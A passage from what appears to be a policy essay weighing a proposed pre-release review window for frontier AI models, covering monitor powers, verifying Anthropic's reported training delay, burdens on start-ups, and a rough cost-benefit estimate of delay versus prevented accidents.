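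Mowshowitz doubts that required tests would have much force, because the large developers already test their models and invite outsiders to test them. His doubt seems justified if the monitor can only comment. The power to pause a product change would give the tests some force, even if the monitor rarely used it.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argues that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's six-week delay because they knew neither the training run's original start date nor when the company would consider its security good enough. A review window that begins when a monitor receives a filing would be easier to verify. But outsiders could calculate the added delay only if the developer disclosed its planned release date, and a developer that wanted to exaggerate the delay could claim an unrealistically early one. An order could solve this by requiring the developer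 to record the planned date when it files.

The post also argues that testing, evaluators and waiting periods are a heavier burden for new companies than for one that has just raised $81 billion. This is a fair concern, because a start-up whose only product is waiting for review has no older model to sell in the meantime, whereas Anthropic could have kept selling Opus 5. Lighter requirements for small developers would help, but they would also apply to a small company that had trained a dangerous model.

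Anthropic's experience suggests that it can withstand some delay. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up a significant part of its lead of several months. Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Yet it completed the largest stock market listing on record that November. On the day Amodei announced the training delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, according to WPXI. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that same day.

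The two sides could compare their claims with a rough calculation. If a ten-day delay cost the developer and its customers $5 million a day, each release would cost $50 million, and the window would pay for itself if it prevented one $1 billion accident every 20 releases. Both the daily cost and the accident rate are invented, and nobody has good estimates of either. People who expect AI accidents to be rare and fixable will find the delay too expensive, while those who think one could cost hundreds of billions of dollars will accept a much longer wait.

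The restart rate *p* is easier to measure, and it affects both the delay and the benefit. If a quarter of windows ended in a change, reviews would take ten days longer on average, but the changes would have removed faults before customers received the models. If almost none did, the window would add less delay, but its benefit would be unclear.
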